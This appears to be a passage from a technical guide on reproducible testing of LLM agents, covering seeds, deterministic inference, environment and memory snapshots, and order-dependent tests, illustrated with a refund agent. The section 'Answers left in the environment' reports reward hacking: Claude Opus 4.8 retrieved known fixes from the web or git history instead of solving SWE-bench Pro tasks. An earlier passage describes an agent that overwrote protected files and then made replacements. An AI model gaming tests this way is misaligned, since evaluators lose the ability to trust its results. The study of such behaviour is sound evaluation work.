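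ReproFuse does 32-bit arithmetic in a fixed order and uses only GPU instructions that give identical results on every type of GPU tested. Across three GPU types and all twelve combinations of model and benchmark, only one token in one problem differed. The difference came from attention, which ReproFuse doesn't yet control.

| Method | Reported cost | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | 24–36% lower throughput in SGLang, according to Gond and colleagues | Output can change with the number or type of GPUs |
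| LLM-42 | Up to 11% of tokens recomputed when all requests in a bulk test were repeatable; 3% higher median response time when 2% of live requests were | Same type of GPU only; cannot reuse stored work on a prompt between turns |
| Tree-based and batch-invariant kernels | 22–63% longer response time, according to Zhang and colleagues | Tested on one type of GPU at a time; compressed (quantised) models not yet covered |
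| Full FP32 | About twice the memory and time of BF16, according to Yuan and colleagues | Rare differences remain |
| LayerCast | 34% less memory than FP32, but still slow | Up to 0.5% of problems differed between types of GPU |
| ReproFuse | 1.2 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, according to Cooper and colleagues | Attention; tested on single GPUs and small models |

LLM-42's limitation on stored results matters especially for agents. Each call an agent makes usually repeats the previous prompt with a little text added, so servers save a lot of time by reusing the stored results for the repeated part.

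Before adopting any of these methods, engineers should check that the inputs are identical. Cooper and colleagues found that the prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts that would otherwise have matched gave different outputs on different GPUs. The differences looked like a hardware effect, but the team eliminated them by holding the date constant.

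The shop may not need exact repeatability if it wants to know how often its agent overpays. Numerical variation then acts much like one more random draw, and repeated runs under realistic load include its effect. But a single changed token can prevent engineers from reproducing a particular failure on a live model.

### What hosted services allow

These methods all require control of the server. A customer of a hosted model gets only the settings the provider offers, and those have changed.

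OpenAI introduced a seed setting in 2023. It said in its guide that outputs would "mostly be identical" if the seed, the other settings and a "system fingerprint" all matched. The fingerprint was a code for its server configuration, which OpenAI expected to change a few times a year. Older advice to fix a seed and set the temperature to zero relies on such controls.

According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, doesn't accept a custom temperature. It doesn't report token probabilities either, so testers can't look for near-ties. Agents that call tools must use the newer Responses API with this model and with the GPT-6.2 models released in November. A developer reports in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that the Responses API has no seed setting and that the one in the older Chat Completions interface is marked as deprecated.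 If that is right, a shop that builds its refund agent on GPT-6 Astra can neither remove the random draws by setting the temperature to zero nor repeat them by fixing a seed.

Keeping the model version fixed has also become harder. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for the older interface, listed dated versions of GPT-5.5 (such as "gpt-5.5-2026-04-23") and many earlier models, but listed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 only under undated names. Dated versions are also temporary. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 is due to shut down on December 11, 2026.

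A model name without a date can stay the same while the service behind it changes. In September, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. A shop whose agent accepts photographs of broken grinders would have had to retest it, even though the model name had not changed. Logging the model name returned in each reply may not be enough to detect such a change. A sample reply published by OpenAI gives the model only as "gpt-6-astra" and includes no fingerprint.

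Other services make similarly weak promises about seeds. In documentation from late 2025, Microsoft described the seed setting on Azure as a best-effort preview feature and warned that allowing longer outputs generally makes them less repeatable. The reference pages of LangChain, a library for building agents, also describe the seed for Google's models as best-effort, with no guarantee. If the caller sets no seed, the service uses a random one.

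Settings differ between models and interfaces, even from the same company, so testers should check the current documentation for the combination they use. They should also inspect the request their program sends, because a logged setting may never reach the model, as happened in Khatchadourian's experiments. If the shop needs exact repetition by a live model, it will probably have to run an open-weight model on its own servers, but tests of that model would not be evidence about the hosted one.

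### What a fixed seed can hide

Suppose the shop does have a fully deterministic server, and its engineers add a nightly test with one fixed seed. The test puts a stale approval in the agent's notes. In that state the agent overpays in 8% of runs, so the chosen seed has a 92% chance of producing a run that passes. If it does, the test will pass every night until somebody changes something, but all those passes count as a single sample because they reproduce the same run.

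A single seed can also miss much worse faults. Before the shop improved its agent, the failure rate in this state was 40%, so a single seed would have missed the problem 60% of the time. An engineer who sees the test fail and tries other seeds runs into the retry problem again, because the chance that at least one of three seeds passes is 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6%. If the engineer then fixes the passing seed, the test will keep passing on later runs.

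A fixed seed also produces false alarms. A harmless edit to the prompt can change the probabilities enough to make the agent act differently, so the new run is in effect a new sample. If the failure rate is 8% both before and after the edit and the two results are independent, the result will change with probability 2 × 0.08 × 0.92, or about 15%. Half of those changes will look like new faults and half like repairs.

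With deterministic inference at temperature zero, the agent either always fails or never fails on any exact input, but a customer who writes "my grinder came broken" may get a different result from one who writes "the grinder arrived broken". The shop still needs to estimate a failure rate, and has to vary the messages to do so.

### When to fix seeds and when to vary them

Engineers should fix the seed when debugging. If an agent paid $120 without approval in one run, they will want to reproduce that run to see which part of the prompt led to the payment. Reproducing it also requires the same starting state and repeatable computation.

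Testers should also use matching seeds to compare two versions of an agent. Suppose that, at a single decision, the old prompt leads to an overpayment when a random draw is below 0.08, and the new prompt does so when it is below 0.05. If both versions get the same draw, their results differ only when it falls between 0.05 and 0.08, so the difference between the results has a variance of 0.03 − 0.03² = 0.029 per pair. With separate draws, the variance is 0.08 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.121, and the comparison needs about four times as many runs for the same precision. This is the best case for matching seeds, because once the two versions write different text, their later draws no longer correspond, and in a long run the advantage may disappear. The comparison also needs many seeds, because one pair of runs shows very little.

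To estimate a failure rate, testers should use a new seed for every run and keep the temperature the agent uses in service. For benchmarks, Yuan and colleagues similarly recommend sampling many times and reporting error bars if there is enough computing power, and using FP32 if there is only enough for a single greedy run. Testers should choose the seeds before they see any results, for example by using seeds 1 to 500 for 500 runs. If the run with seed 317 overpays, they can reuse that seed to investigate it, but they should still count every run, including that one.

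## Saving and restoring the agent's environment

Using a fixed seed and a deterministic server reproduces a run only if the rest of the starting state is also the same. If the agent pays a refund in Monday's test, for example, it starts Tuesday's test with a different database. Before each run, testers therefore restore an environment snapshot, a saved copy of the files, databases, services and clock that the agent acts on. They save the agent's notes separately so they can pair one environment with several versions of the notes.

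### What to save

| Part | In the refund agent's environment | What can go wrong if it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Returns policy | The agent reads a different rule |
| Installed packages | Libraries behind the agent's tools | A new version formats prices differently |
| Databases | Orders, refunds, approvals | The agent finds an earlier refund and refuses to pay |
| Running processes | The server that runs the tools | A process remembers an order that has since changed |
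| Clock | Monday, day 30 | The return window closes |
| Network responses | The courier's delivery record | The courier corrects the delivery date |
| Credentials | Key for the payment service | An expired key causes errors that look like the agent's |
| Resource limits | Memory, processor time, timeouts | The system kills a tool that would have finished |

These parts also have to match. The tool server might keep recently viewed orders in its own memory to save time. If testers restore the database but leave the server running, the database shows no refund for the grinder while the server still returns Monday's refund, so the agent refuses to pay. In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) describe this kind of mismatch in coding agents. If only the files are restored, a process still has data in memory that is no longer on disk, and if only the process is restored, it works with files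 that have changed. Their system saves both between the agent's actions, when no program is halfway through writing a file.

### Four ways to save it

A container runs programs in isolation but shares the core of the host's operating system. Its image holds the files and packages it starts from. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer, and a snapshot of one can include the memory of every running program. A process checkpoint covers only one program and its child processes. CRIU, a Linux tool, writes their memory and list of open files to disk and can later restore the processes. Database rollback is the narrowest method. Testers open a transaction, a group of changes that the database can undo together, and cancel it after the run.

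The times below come from Dong and colleagues, who did not include database rollback in their comparison.

| Method | What it preserves | What escapes it | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container image | Files and packages | Running programs; data on attached storage | 0.05–10 s | 1–10 s, including a restart |
| Virtual-machine snapshot (Firecracker) | Memory and running programs | The disk, unless testers save it too | 0.2–2 s | 0.12–0.7 s |
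| Process checkpoint (CRIU) | Memory and open-file list of one group of processes | File contents; the far end of network connections | 0.1–1 s | About 0.01 s if memory loads on demand |
| Database rollback | Rows in one database | Files, programs, other databases, some ID counters | Almost none | Usually short, but depends on the changes |

None of the four undoes anything on another company's servers.

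A memory snapshot also saves the position of any random number generator in the saved programs. If the shop ran its own model inside the snapshot, a hundred restored runs could repeat the same random draws, so testers would have to supply a new seed after each restore. Rollback doesn't work well when the agent's tools use several database connections, because one connection normally can't read another's uncommitted changes.

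DeltaBox saves and restores an agent's environment much faster than container images or virtual-machine snapshots, because it saves only what has changed. Between steps, the coding agents that Dong and colleagues studied changed about 12% of their process memory and 0.005% of their files on average. DeltaBox freezes the current layer of file changes and puts an empty layer on top, so it can restore files by switching layers. It also keeps a frozen copy of the process, which it can clone to restore it. Saving takes about 11 milliseconds and restoring about 2. But the frozen copies take up memory, and without limits, total memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints.

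That speed matters to a program that explores many alternatives and backtracks after almost every action, but the shop resets only once per run. If a container takes 10 seconds to restore, 1,000 resets take 2.8 hours one after another, or 17 minutes on ten machines. A container image and a copy of the database are enough for the refund agent.

### One reset cycle

1. Restore. A script starts new containers from the saved image, loads the database copy and gives the payment tool a test key that can't move real money.
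2. Verify. The script computes a hash, a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever the data does, and compares it with the hash stored alongside the snapshot. For the database it hashes the rows in a fixed order, because two databases with the same rows can arrange them differently on disk.
3. Set the clock. The script sets the date to Monday and then asks every component for the date, including the scaffold, which may write it into the prompt. Containers take the time from the host machine, so testers need a virtual machine or a library that intercepts requests for the time. Moving the clock back by months can break encrypted connections, because a security certificate may not be valid yet on the pretended date.
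4. Run the agent once.
5. Export the final state. The script copies the database, files and outgoing messages before any grading. Compared with the start, the copy should show one new approval, one refund and perhaps an email to the customer.
6. Discard. The script deletes the containers and the database even if the run passed. Cleaning them up instead would require a complete list of everything the agent had changed.

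The grader should work on the exported copy, because grading can also alter the environment. Dong and colleagues note that running software tests leaves caches and temporary files behind. DeltaBox therefore saves the state before each round of tests and restores it afterwards.

Hashes catch differences that a check of behaviour would miss. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to repair an astronomy library and leave six deliberately damaged image files untouched. The agent overwrote them with valid images, then made new damaged files to replace them. The library rejected the replacements as it had the originals, but their contents differed, and the run failed.

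### Signs of an incomplete reset

If Monday's refund survived every reset, a perfect agent would pass the first of 100 runs and correctly refuse to pay in the other 99, so its measured pass rate would be 1%. Most leftovers are harder to spot, but they leave signs:

- The hash changes in an empty cycle. Testers restore the snapshot, wait for as long as a normal run takes without starting the agent, and export the state. Any difference means that a background job or another test is writing to the environment.
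- Results change when testers shuffle the order of the tests, or the pass rate falls steadily through a batch.
- ID numbers carry on from the previous run. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, ID counters don't go back when a transaction does, so refund 501 in one run may be followed by 502 in the next.
- The exported refund has Tuesday's date, which means some component is reading the real clock.
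- Order lookups are much faster from the second run onwards, which suggests that a cache survived.

### Restoring some paths and not others

AgentRewind is a recovery system for coding agents rather than a testing tool, but its design involves the same problem of what to restore. An agent that gets stuck can return to an earlier point in its run. AgentRewind restores the files and conversation to that point and adds a summary of the failed attempt. To do this, it saves the working directory to a private git repository around every model call and tool call.

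Zhuang and colleagues divide paths into three classes. AgentRewind reverts tracked paths, which hold the task's files. It deletes volatile paths, such as caches and build directories, because programs can recreate them. It leaves excluded paths as they are. These include settings files, which may contain passwords, and the hidden ".git" directories where projects keep their version history. AgentRewind copies those histories separately, but it does not copy one at the top level of the working directory, so an agent's commits there survive a rewind. The snapshot also omits empty directories, most file permissions, network requests and programs running elsewhere.

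Leaving passwords out of a snapshot is sensible when the snapshot is used for recovery. In testing, if the settings files that hold those passwords are left out too, restoring the snapshot doesn't undo an agent's edits to them, so the next run starts from a different state. Testers should discard the whole environment between runs and supply the credentials again.

Zhuang and colleagues measured the effect of restoring only part of an agent's state. On 82 engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 62.2% without rewinding and 87.8% with full AgentRewind. Success fell to 43.9% when the system restored the conversation but not the files, which left the agent with a record that no longer matched its files. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, full AgentRewind brought a smaller gain, from 78.7% to 83.1%. These figures measure how well agents recover, not how exactly the files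 are restored, but they suggest that a partial reset can be worse than no reset.

### Services outside the snapshot

The refund agent depends on a payment company, a courier and a human supervisor, and the shop can't include any of them in a snapshot. Dong and colleagues list three ways to handle remote changes that a snapshot can't undo. The remote service can offer its own transactions. The system can hold back outgoing actions, for example by keeping the email to the customer in a queue until the run ends and then deleting it. Or it can send a compensating action, such as cancelling the refund. Cancelling doesn't restore the starting state, because the payment company's records now show both a refund and a cancellation.

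Most testers avoid the problem by replacing the service, and the replacements differ in realism.

A frozen copy is the real software with data from a fixed date. The shop could keep a frozen copy of its own returns-policy website, which the agent could search and browse as usual. But the copy gradually goes out of date, and the shop can't copy a payment system it doesn't own.

A cache stores the service's past answers and returns them when the same request comes up again. Yagubyan found that agents often word the same request differently, so "order 1042" and "#1042" might need the same entry. Testers must decide whether a request with no stored answer stops the run or goes to the live service. A simple cache also doesn't reflect changes the agent makes. After the agent pays the refund, a cached lookup still shows it as unpaid, so the agent might pay again because of the test setup. Caches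 therefore suit services that the agent only reads, such as the courier's delivery records. Replay is a different technique, which serves recorded results in the order of an earlier run.

A simulator is a small program that imitates the service and keeps track of changes. It can answer any request it supports, and once the agent has paid a refund, the simulator will show it. Testers can also make it time out. However, it contains only the behaviour its makers thought of. If a simulated supervisor approves every request within a second, testers can't see what the agent does when the real one asks a question or is slow to reply.

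Live access is the most realistic option on the day of the test and the hardest to repeat. Terminal-Bench 2.0 used container images fixed in advance, but its tasks could still reach the internet. The notes on version 2.1 report that outside dependencies had since changed in nine of the 89 tasks (Terminal-Bench, 2026). The new version repaired 28 tasks in all, for this and other reasons, and one combination of agent and model scored 12.1% higher. Web access can also expose a test's answers. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* says that evaluators who allow web searches have to keep updating a list of banned sites.

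For the shop, a simulator for payments and approvals, plus a cache for the courier, would cover most runs. If the payment company has a test service, a few runs against it would show whether the simulator behaves like the real payment service.

### Rebuilding an environment from a trace

Sometimes nobody saved a snapshot, and the record of a run is the only evidence of the starting state. In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) try to reconstruct the starting state from such records. They used this method to turn real users' sessions with coding agents into 129 test tasks.

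LLM agents reconstruct the environment. They collect the file contents that appear in the trace and restore the earlier version of any file the session changed. They download public datasets and write plausible substitutes for missing material. They use the order of events to decide which packages belong in the starting environment, including a library if the session used it successfully before installing anything and leaving it out if the session installed it halfway through.

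The system then repeats the original tool calls in order, and another LLM agent scores how closely each result matches the recorded one, from 0 to 1. Low scores point to missing files or wrong package versions. The agents fix these problems and try again, typically for up to three rounds.

In trials on separate calibration sets, human reviewers accepted 38 of 46 rebuilt sets of files. The system built and scored 132 of 143 environments, with a mean score of 0.92, and 119 of them scored at least 0.8. The repairs helped most in hard cases, where a simpler method had done badly, and raised the mean there from 0.53 to 0.82. In easy cases the mean fell from 0.99 to 0.93, which Shi and colleagues take as a sign that further repair can do damage. Both changes may be partly due to chance, because the team sorted the cases by their scores under the simpler method, and unusually high or low scores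 tend to move towards the middle when measured again.

A high score shows that the environment returns the right results for the original agent's calls. But a different agent may open a file that the first one never touched, and that file may be missing or invented. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks still lacked core files after human checks. They also excluded requests that needed private services or remote systems they couldn't reproduce, which would probably rule out the refund agent. A snapshot taken on the day is much better evidence, and the shop can make one in seconds.

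### Memory and time limits

Two environments with identical files can give different results if one has more memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026, measured the effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic ran the same Claude model with the same scaffold and tasks under six configurations, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit.

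| Resources | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No clear difference (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 percentage points higher (p < 0.01) |

Under strict enforcement, the system guaranteed each container its recommended memory and killed it as soon as it used more, so a brief spike could end a run. Tripling the limit prevented most of these crashes but barely changed the score, because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway.

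Above three times the recommended amount, the extra memory changed what agents could do. The score rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6, so fewer crashes can't explain most of the gain. In one task, some models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages. This works with generous limits, but with tight ones the container runs out of memory before the agent starts writing its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves and need far less memory, so the limit affects which model scores better.

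The effect depends on the tasks. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of bug fixes in real software, increasing the memory fivefold raised scores by only 1.54 points. Epoch AI considers the environment a moderate influence compared with the scaffold, unless the environment is broken or the agent can exploit it. It found that changing the scaffold changed scores on a version of SWE-bench by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for another model.

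Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher limit at which the system kills the container, set so that scores at the two levels agree within noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended amount met this condition. Scores still varied by almost 2 points across the moderate range of resource settings, and Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the configurations match. Terminal-Bench has since used this method to set resources for version 4.0, which gives agents eight hours per task, and now treats any change to those resources as a reason to rerun the agents.

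A benchmark can set limits that keep crashes out of the score, but a shop certifying its agent should use the same limits as its live service. The refund agent needs little memory, so timeouts matter more than memory limits. If the live payment tool times out after five seconds but the test version waits for a minute, the tests won't show whether the agent pays twice after a timeout.

### Answers left in the environment

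An environment can also contain the solution to the test. SWE-bench Pro asks agents to solve problems that the developers of public software projects have already solved, so the fixes are on the web and may also be in the project's saved history. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, 2026) audits 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on this benchmark. Jain works for Cursor, which sells an AI coding product.

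An auditing agent read each run without knowing whether it had passed. It judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. In 57% of all runs, the audited agent found the fix on the public web, and in 9% it searched the project's git history for the later commit that contained it.

Cursor then ran the benchmark again in a stricter environment. It replaced each project's history with a single commit and blocked internet access except to a list of sites that supply software packages. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 fell by less than one point.

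If 63% of Opus 4.8's successes came from retrieval, those successes contributed about 55 points to its score. It lost only 14 points when Cursor closed off the sources, so it could apparently solve about three-quarters of those problems without looking up the answer. Blocking the web also removes ordinary documentation, which may explain part of the fall. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, and an agent may be able to pass some of those only by copying the original fix.

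Cursor has a commercial interest here because it promotes its private benchmark as an alternative to public ones, but its own model had the largest fall on SWE-bench Pro. The drop in scores is also stronger evidence than the 63% figure, which depends on the auditing agent's judgement.

SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed later history from their images, but other clues can remain. In a related benchmark, one task concerned a 2019 bug in the program jq. The image dated from after the fix, so its installed copy of jq worked correctly. The agent couldn't reproduce the bug, concluded that a fix already existed, and went looking for it.

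The shop could make the same mistake with its order database. If it tests the agent on last month's complaints using a copy of the database made today, the records may already show which refunds a supervisor approved. The agent could then pay the right amount by looking up the approved refund. To test whether the agent can decide on the refund without that record, the shop needs a copy from just before each customer wrote in.

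## Testing an agent that carries memory between tasks

Restoring the order database removes Monday's refund but leaves the agent's note about it. Testers have to save and restore the agent's memory as carefully as its environment to find out what it does with that note. They also have to choose which memories to test, because the agent has different notes on each customer and every task may add another.

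### How a memory changes a later action

In most agents the model itself stays the same between tasks, so memory affects an action only through the text in the prompt. That text has four main sources:

- Conversation history is the record of the current conversation, which the scaffold repeats in every prompt. If the supervisor wrote "go ahead" about the grinder, those words are still there when the customer asks about a second item.
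- A compacted summary replaces the history when it gets too long, and the model that writes it can drop or merge details. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, give an example in which two emails promise severance of £15,000 to one employee and £25,000 to another. The summary turns these into a range for European staff, and the agent then tells a third employee to expect £20,000.
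- Retrieved notes stay outside the prompt until a search selects the ones that look relevant. The search can return an outdated note, or one about a different person.
- Learned procedures are instructions that the agent writes for itself. After a $40 refund, the refund agent might save "look up order, pay, close ticket". Those steps omit the supervisor's approval, because a $40 refund didn't need it.

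### What to save in a memory snapshot

A memory snapshot is a versioned copy of what the agent has stored from earlier work. A text file of the notes is not enough, because the same notes can lead to different prompts.

| Part | In the refund agent | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored items | Notes and summaries, with dates, customer IDs and deletion marks | An old approval looks current |
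| Index | The data that the search uses to find notes | A rebuilt index ranks the notes differently |
| Retrieval settings | Number of notes per prompt; version of the model that compares meanings | The approval drops from third place to fourth and out of the prompt |
| Writer | Code, prompt and model that save, merge and delete notes | The next run saves different notes |
| Pending work | Queue for the nightly clean-up | The notes change after testers restore them |

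Once a run adds to the memory, it matters which model writes it. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) took agents through 50 to 200 sessions of simulated work. In some runs they replaced the model that maintained the memory partway through, then compared each with a matching run that kept the old model. When the model regularly rewrote the memory, the new model lost facts that the old one kept. Replacing the model made little difference when the memory consisted of stored records that were searched later. A fixed program scored the answers, so the result doesn't depend on an LLM judge.

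Restoring only part of an agent's stored state can leave most of a behaviour change in place. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) reports an experiment in which the file describing an agent's character was changed from careful to decisive, and the agent then collected memories under the new description. An LLM judge's score for decisiveness rose from 2.0 to 7.0. Restoring the original file but keeping the memories lowered the score only to 5.4, so 68% of the change remained. The experiment used five tasks and one family of models, so the percentage is rough. Still, the shop shouldn't assume that restoring last month's prompt will undo later changes in the agent's behaviour.

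Even reading from memory can change it, because some systems rank notes partly by when the agent last used them. Al-Tawaha et al. and Zhu et al. both avoid this by testing in read-only mode. The shop could instead give each run its own copy of the snapshot and delete the copy afterwards. This would also let the agent save a note and use it later in the same run.

After restoring a snapshot, testers should run a few fixed searches and check that the same notes come back in the same order. They should also log the memory text included in each prompt. Otherwise they can't tell whether an agent that overpaid had seen the old approval.

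### How strongly memory affects behaviour

A memory can change an agent's action even when it has nothing to do with the task. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, wrote 105 invented work tasks, each requiring one tool call. In one, the agent must merge a large product catalogue and can choose a quick or a comprehensive check. The model saw either no memories of the user, five or six neutral ones, or five or six that revealed a trait such as impatience (for example, that the user skims novels). The team ran every condition five times. A rule-based program measured the share of important settings that moved to a worse value than in the run without memories. Across eight models, the average share was 38% to 83% with the trait memories and 5% to 12% with the neutral ones.

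These figures show how strongly memory can affect an agent, but not how often it does so in ordinary use. An LLM had refined each scenario over four attempts to make the effect on GPT-5.2 as large as possible. The memories also tended to share words with the tool's settings. Swapping memories between scenarios to remove the shared words left 85% of the effect for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4. Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced its rate from 50% to 33%, still far above the 7% with neutral memories.

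The shop should copy the neutral condition. If testers compare a stale approval only with empty notes, they can't tell whether the approval changed the agent's behaviour or any notes would have. A third set of notes, of similar length but about delivery preferences, would distinguish these explanations.

Irrelevant notes may do more damage when the agent has to find something among them. *STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) moved the key requirements of four personal-assistant tasks from the instructions into the agent's memory. The average score was 67.3 out of 100. It fell to 44.0 when irrelevant entries were added, to 37.3 with contradictory versions of the facts, and to 33.8 with plausible but wrong rules. This is weak evidence, because it covers four tasks and one model. More than half of the drop from irrelevant entries came from a single task, whose score fell from 77 to 23.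 The paper presents this only as a diagnostic study.

The stale approval in the refund agent's notes was true when the agent wrote it. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this kind of error, with 234 invented scenarios in which facts change over many sessions. It scores each answer as current, outdated or otherwise wrong. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best existing method gave the current answer to 20.5% of the questions. The paper's own method, which marks replaced facts and flags everything that depended on them, reached 36.3%. Each figure comes from a single run, and the scenarios were designed to make shortcuts fail, such as trusting the most frequently mentioned value.

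Putting the right facts in the prompt doesn't solve the problem. In a version of an older benchmark that supplies all the relevant facts, the same model failed 36 of 306 questions, and LLM judges attributed 16 of those failures to outdated information. Human reviewers tended to attribute failures to outdated information less often than the judges did, so the true count is probably below 16.

Fan and colleagues also included scenarios in which the old decision still holds and an agent that discards it gets the answer wrong. The shop's tests need such cases too. For example, if the supervisor approved the grinder refund and the connection then dropped, the agent should pay the refund without asking again.

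### The order in which memory is built

An agent can end up with different memories when it processes the same records in a different order. *RoutePrism* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) fed users' records to several memory systems in their original order and then in reverse, leaving the text and dates unchanged. One system grouped similar records and kept only the last to arrive in each group. Across 63 questions about 29 users, an average of 5.7% of the records found in at least one of that system's two memories were in both.

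The team then tested whether the lost records mattered. For 33 of the questions, one order had discarded the record that supported the correct answer. Accuracy on these questions was 21% without the record and 88% after the researchers restored it. Adding a different record instead, with the prompt kept at the same length, gave only 28%.

These users had only four to seven records each, and the team had designed this memory system to expose the problem. LLMs also selected the questions and identified the supporting records. A second test used 470 questions, histories of 38 to 62 sessions, and a memory that kept the eight most recently received sessions. An LLM graded the answers. Accuracy was 20.6% when sessions arrived in their original order and 8.1% when they arrived in reverse. Customers don't write in reverse order, but the shop could reverse the order itself by importing old tickets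 newest first when it changes its memory system.

A list of surviving records doesn't show every change. Another system in the study, which writes summaries, used the same records in 62 of 63 cases, but the text of its summaries changed in all 63.

Two memory systems can also make the same choices in every test and still respond differently when someone rearranges the records. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReplayLens*, separately trained five pairs of small neural networks to read a log of actions and scores and pick the action with the highest total. In each pair, the first network worked from the totals, while the second read the log record by record. The two made identical choices from the original logs and from an empty memory. The researchers then moved whole records to new positions, which leaves the totals unchanged. The first network changed none of its choices, and the second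 changed 54% to 80% of them.

Neither network was a language model. When hosted LLMs received similar logs, swapping the scores between actions changed their decisions, but moving whole records did not. The network experiment is therefore better evidence about what a pass rate can miss than about how LLM agents behave. An engineer who moves the refund agent's notes to a new database should test the agent with the notes rearranged, even if the ordinary pass rate has not changed.

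Since an LLM can answer differently even with the same memory, both studies subtract that variation:

excess disagreement = disagreement between two memories − average disagreement within each memory

Suppose the result is pass or fail, and the failure rates with the two memories are p and q. Two runs with different memories disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs with the same memory disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q), which averages p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). Subtracting this average from the first probability gives (p − q)². For the refund agent, which overpays in 0.1% of runs with clean notes and 8% with a stale approval, the difference is 0.079², or about 0.6%. The measure works well for choices that vary a lot, but it gives a small value even when a rare failure becomes eighty times as common. To study overpayments, the shop should compare the two failure rates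 directly.

### Checks from research on flaky tests

Software engineers have long studied how one test affects another, and their methods carry over to agents with some changes. *Reduction of Test Re-runs by Prioritizing Potential Order Dependent Flaky Tests* (2025) counts a test as order-dependent only if it always gives the same result when the tests run in a fixed order.

*Detecting and Evaluating Order-Dependent Flaky Tests in JavaScript* (2025) divides order-dependent tests into two kinds. A victim passes alone but fails after a polluter, a test that changes something they share. A brittle test fails alone and passes only after another test sets up what it needs. A cleaner is a test that undoes a polluter's change. *On the Use of Mutation in Injecting Test Order-Dependency* (2021) describes a project in which one test leaves a connection setting changed, a second test then fails, and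 a third resets the setting.

A test can also change the state it depends on, which affects its own later runs. Ke (2025), in *A Novel Approach to Repair Non-Idempotent-Outcome Tests with an LLM-Based Agent*, gives the example of a test that checks whether a variable is 0 and then sets it to 1. The test passes the first time and fails when it runs again in the same environment. Ke found 172 tests of this kind in 20 open-source projects.

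All of these can happen with the refund agent. Monday's run is a polluter because of the note it leaves. If the second request is the same as the first, the test has contaminated itself. A brittle test might pass only because an earlier task saved the note "Refunds over $100 need approval". A nightly job that deletes old approvals is a cleaner, and it can hide the problem if it runs between tests but not between a customer's two requests.

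*Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses* (2022), a literature review, describes tools that find such tests by running them in random orders, in consecutive pairs, or twice in the same virtual machine. An agent's results can vary even when the order is fixed, so testers have to compare failure rates instead of single results.

| Software check | Procedure for an agent |
|---|---|
| Run the test alone | Run the task many times, each time from a clean memory snapshot |
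| Shuffle the tests | Run the tasks in many random orders, restoring the database before each task but keeping the memory; compare each task's failure rate after different predecessors |
| Run two tests in succession | Run task A and save the memory; run task B many times from copies of it; repeat with new runs of A |
| Run the test twice | Restore the database and clock but keep the memory, then run the same task again; repeat the whole pair many times |

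The first check should come before the others. *A Generic Approach to Fix Test Flakiness in Real-World Projects* (2024) points out that flakiness unrelated to order also appears when a test runs by itself. If the refund agent overpays even when it starts with clean notes, an earlier task isn't the only cause.

These checks need many more runs for an agent than for ordinary software. If a stale approval leads to an overpayment in 8% of runs, testers need 36 runs after the polluter for a 95% chance of seeing at least one overpayment, since 0.92³⁶ is just under 0.05. A suite of 40 tasks has 40 × 39 = 1,560 ordered pairs, so testing every pair 36 times would take 56,160 runs.

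The shop can avoid most of that work by comparing the agent's memory before and after each task and following up only the tasks that changed it, starting with those whose notes mention money or permission. Many of the changes will be harmless. Ke cites earlier research in which only a small share of the tests that altered shared state went on to affect another test. Testing in pairs misses problems that appear only after many notes have built up.

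### Three ways to arrange the runs

Testers can reset the agent to one memory snapshot before every run, sample many histories (sequences of earlier tasks) and run the agent from the memory each one produced, or let the memory grow and test the agent at intervals. The table shows how a shop might use 1,000 runs in each design.

| Design | Use of 1,000 runs | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to one snapshot | All 1,000 from the same memory | With this memory, the agent overpays in under 1% of runs |
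| Sample many histories | 10 from each of 100 histories | Across the memories it has in service, the agent overpays in under 1% of runs |
| Let memory grow | 20 at each of 5 points in 10 histories | The overpayment rate does not rise as notes accumulate |

Resetting the agent to the same snapshot before each run is the simplest design and the best for comparing two versions of a prompt. Liang and colleagues started a new agent for every run of their main benchmark so that old memories would not affect the results. This kind of test does not show how an agent behaves after six months of work.

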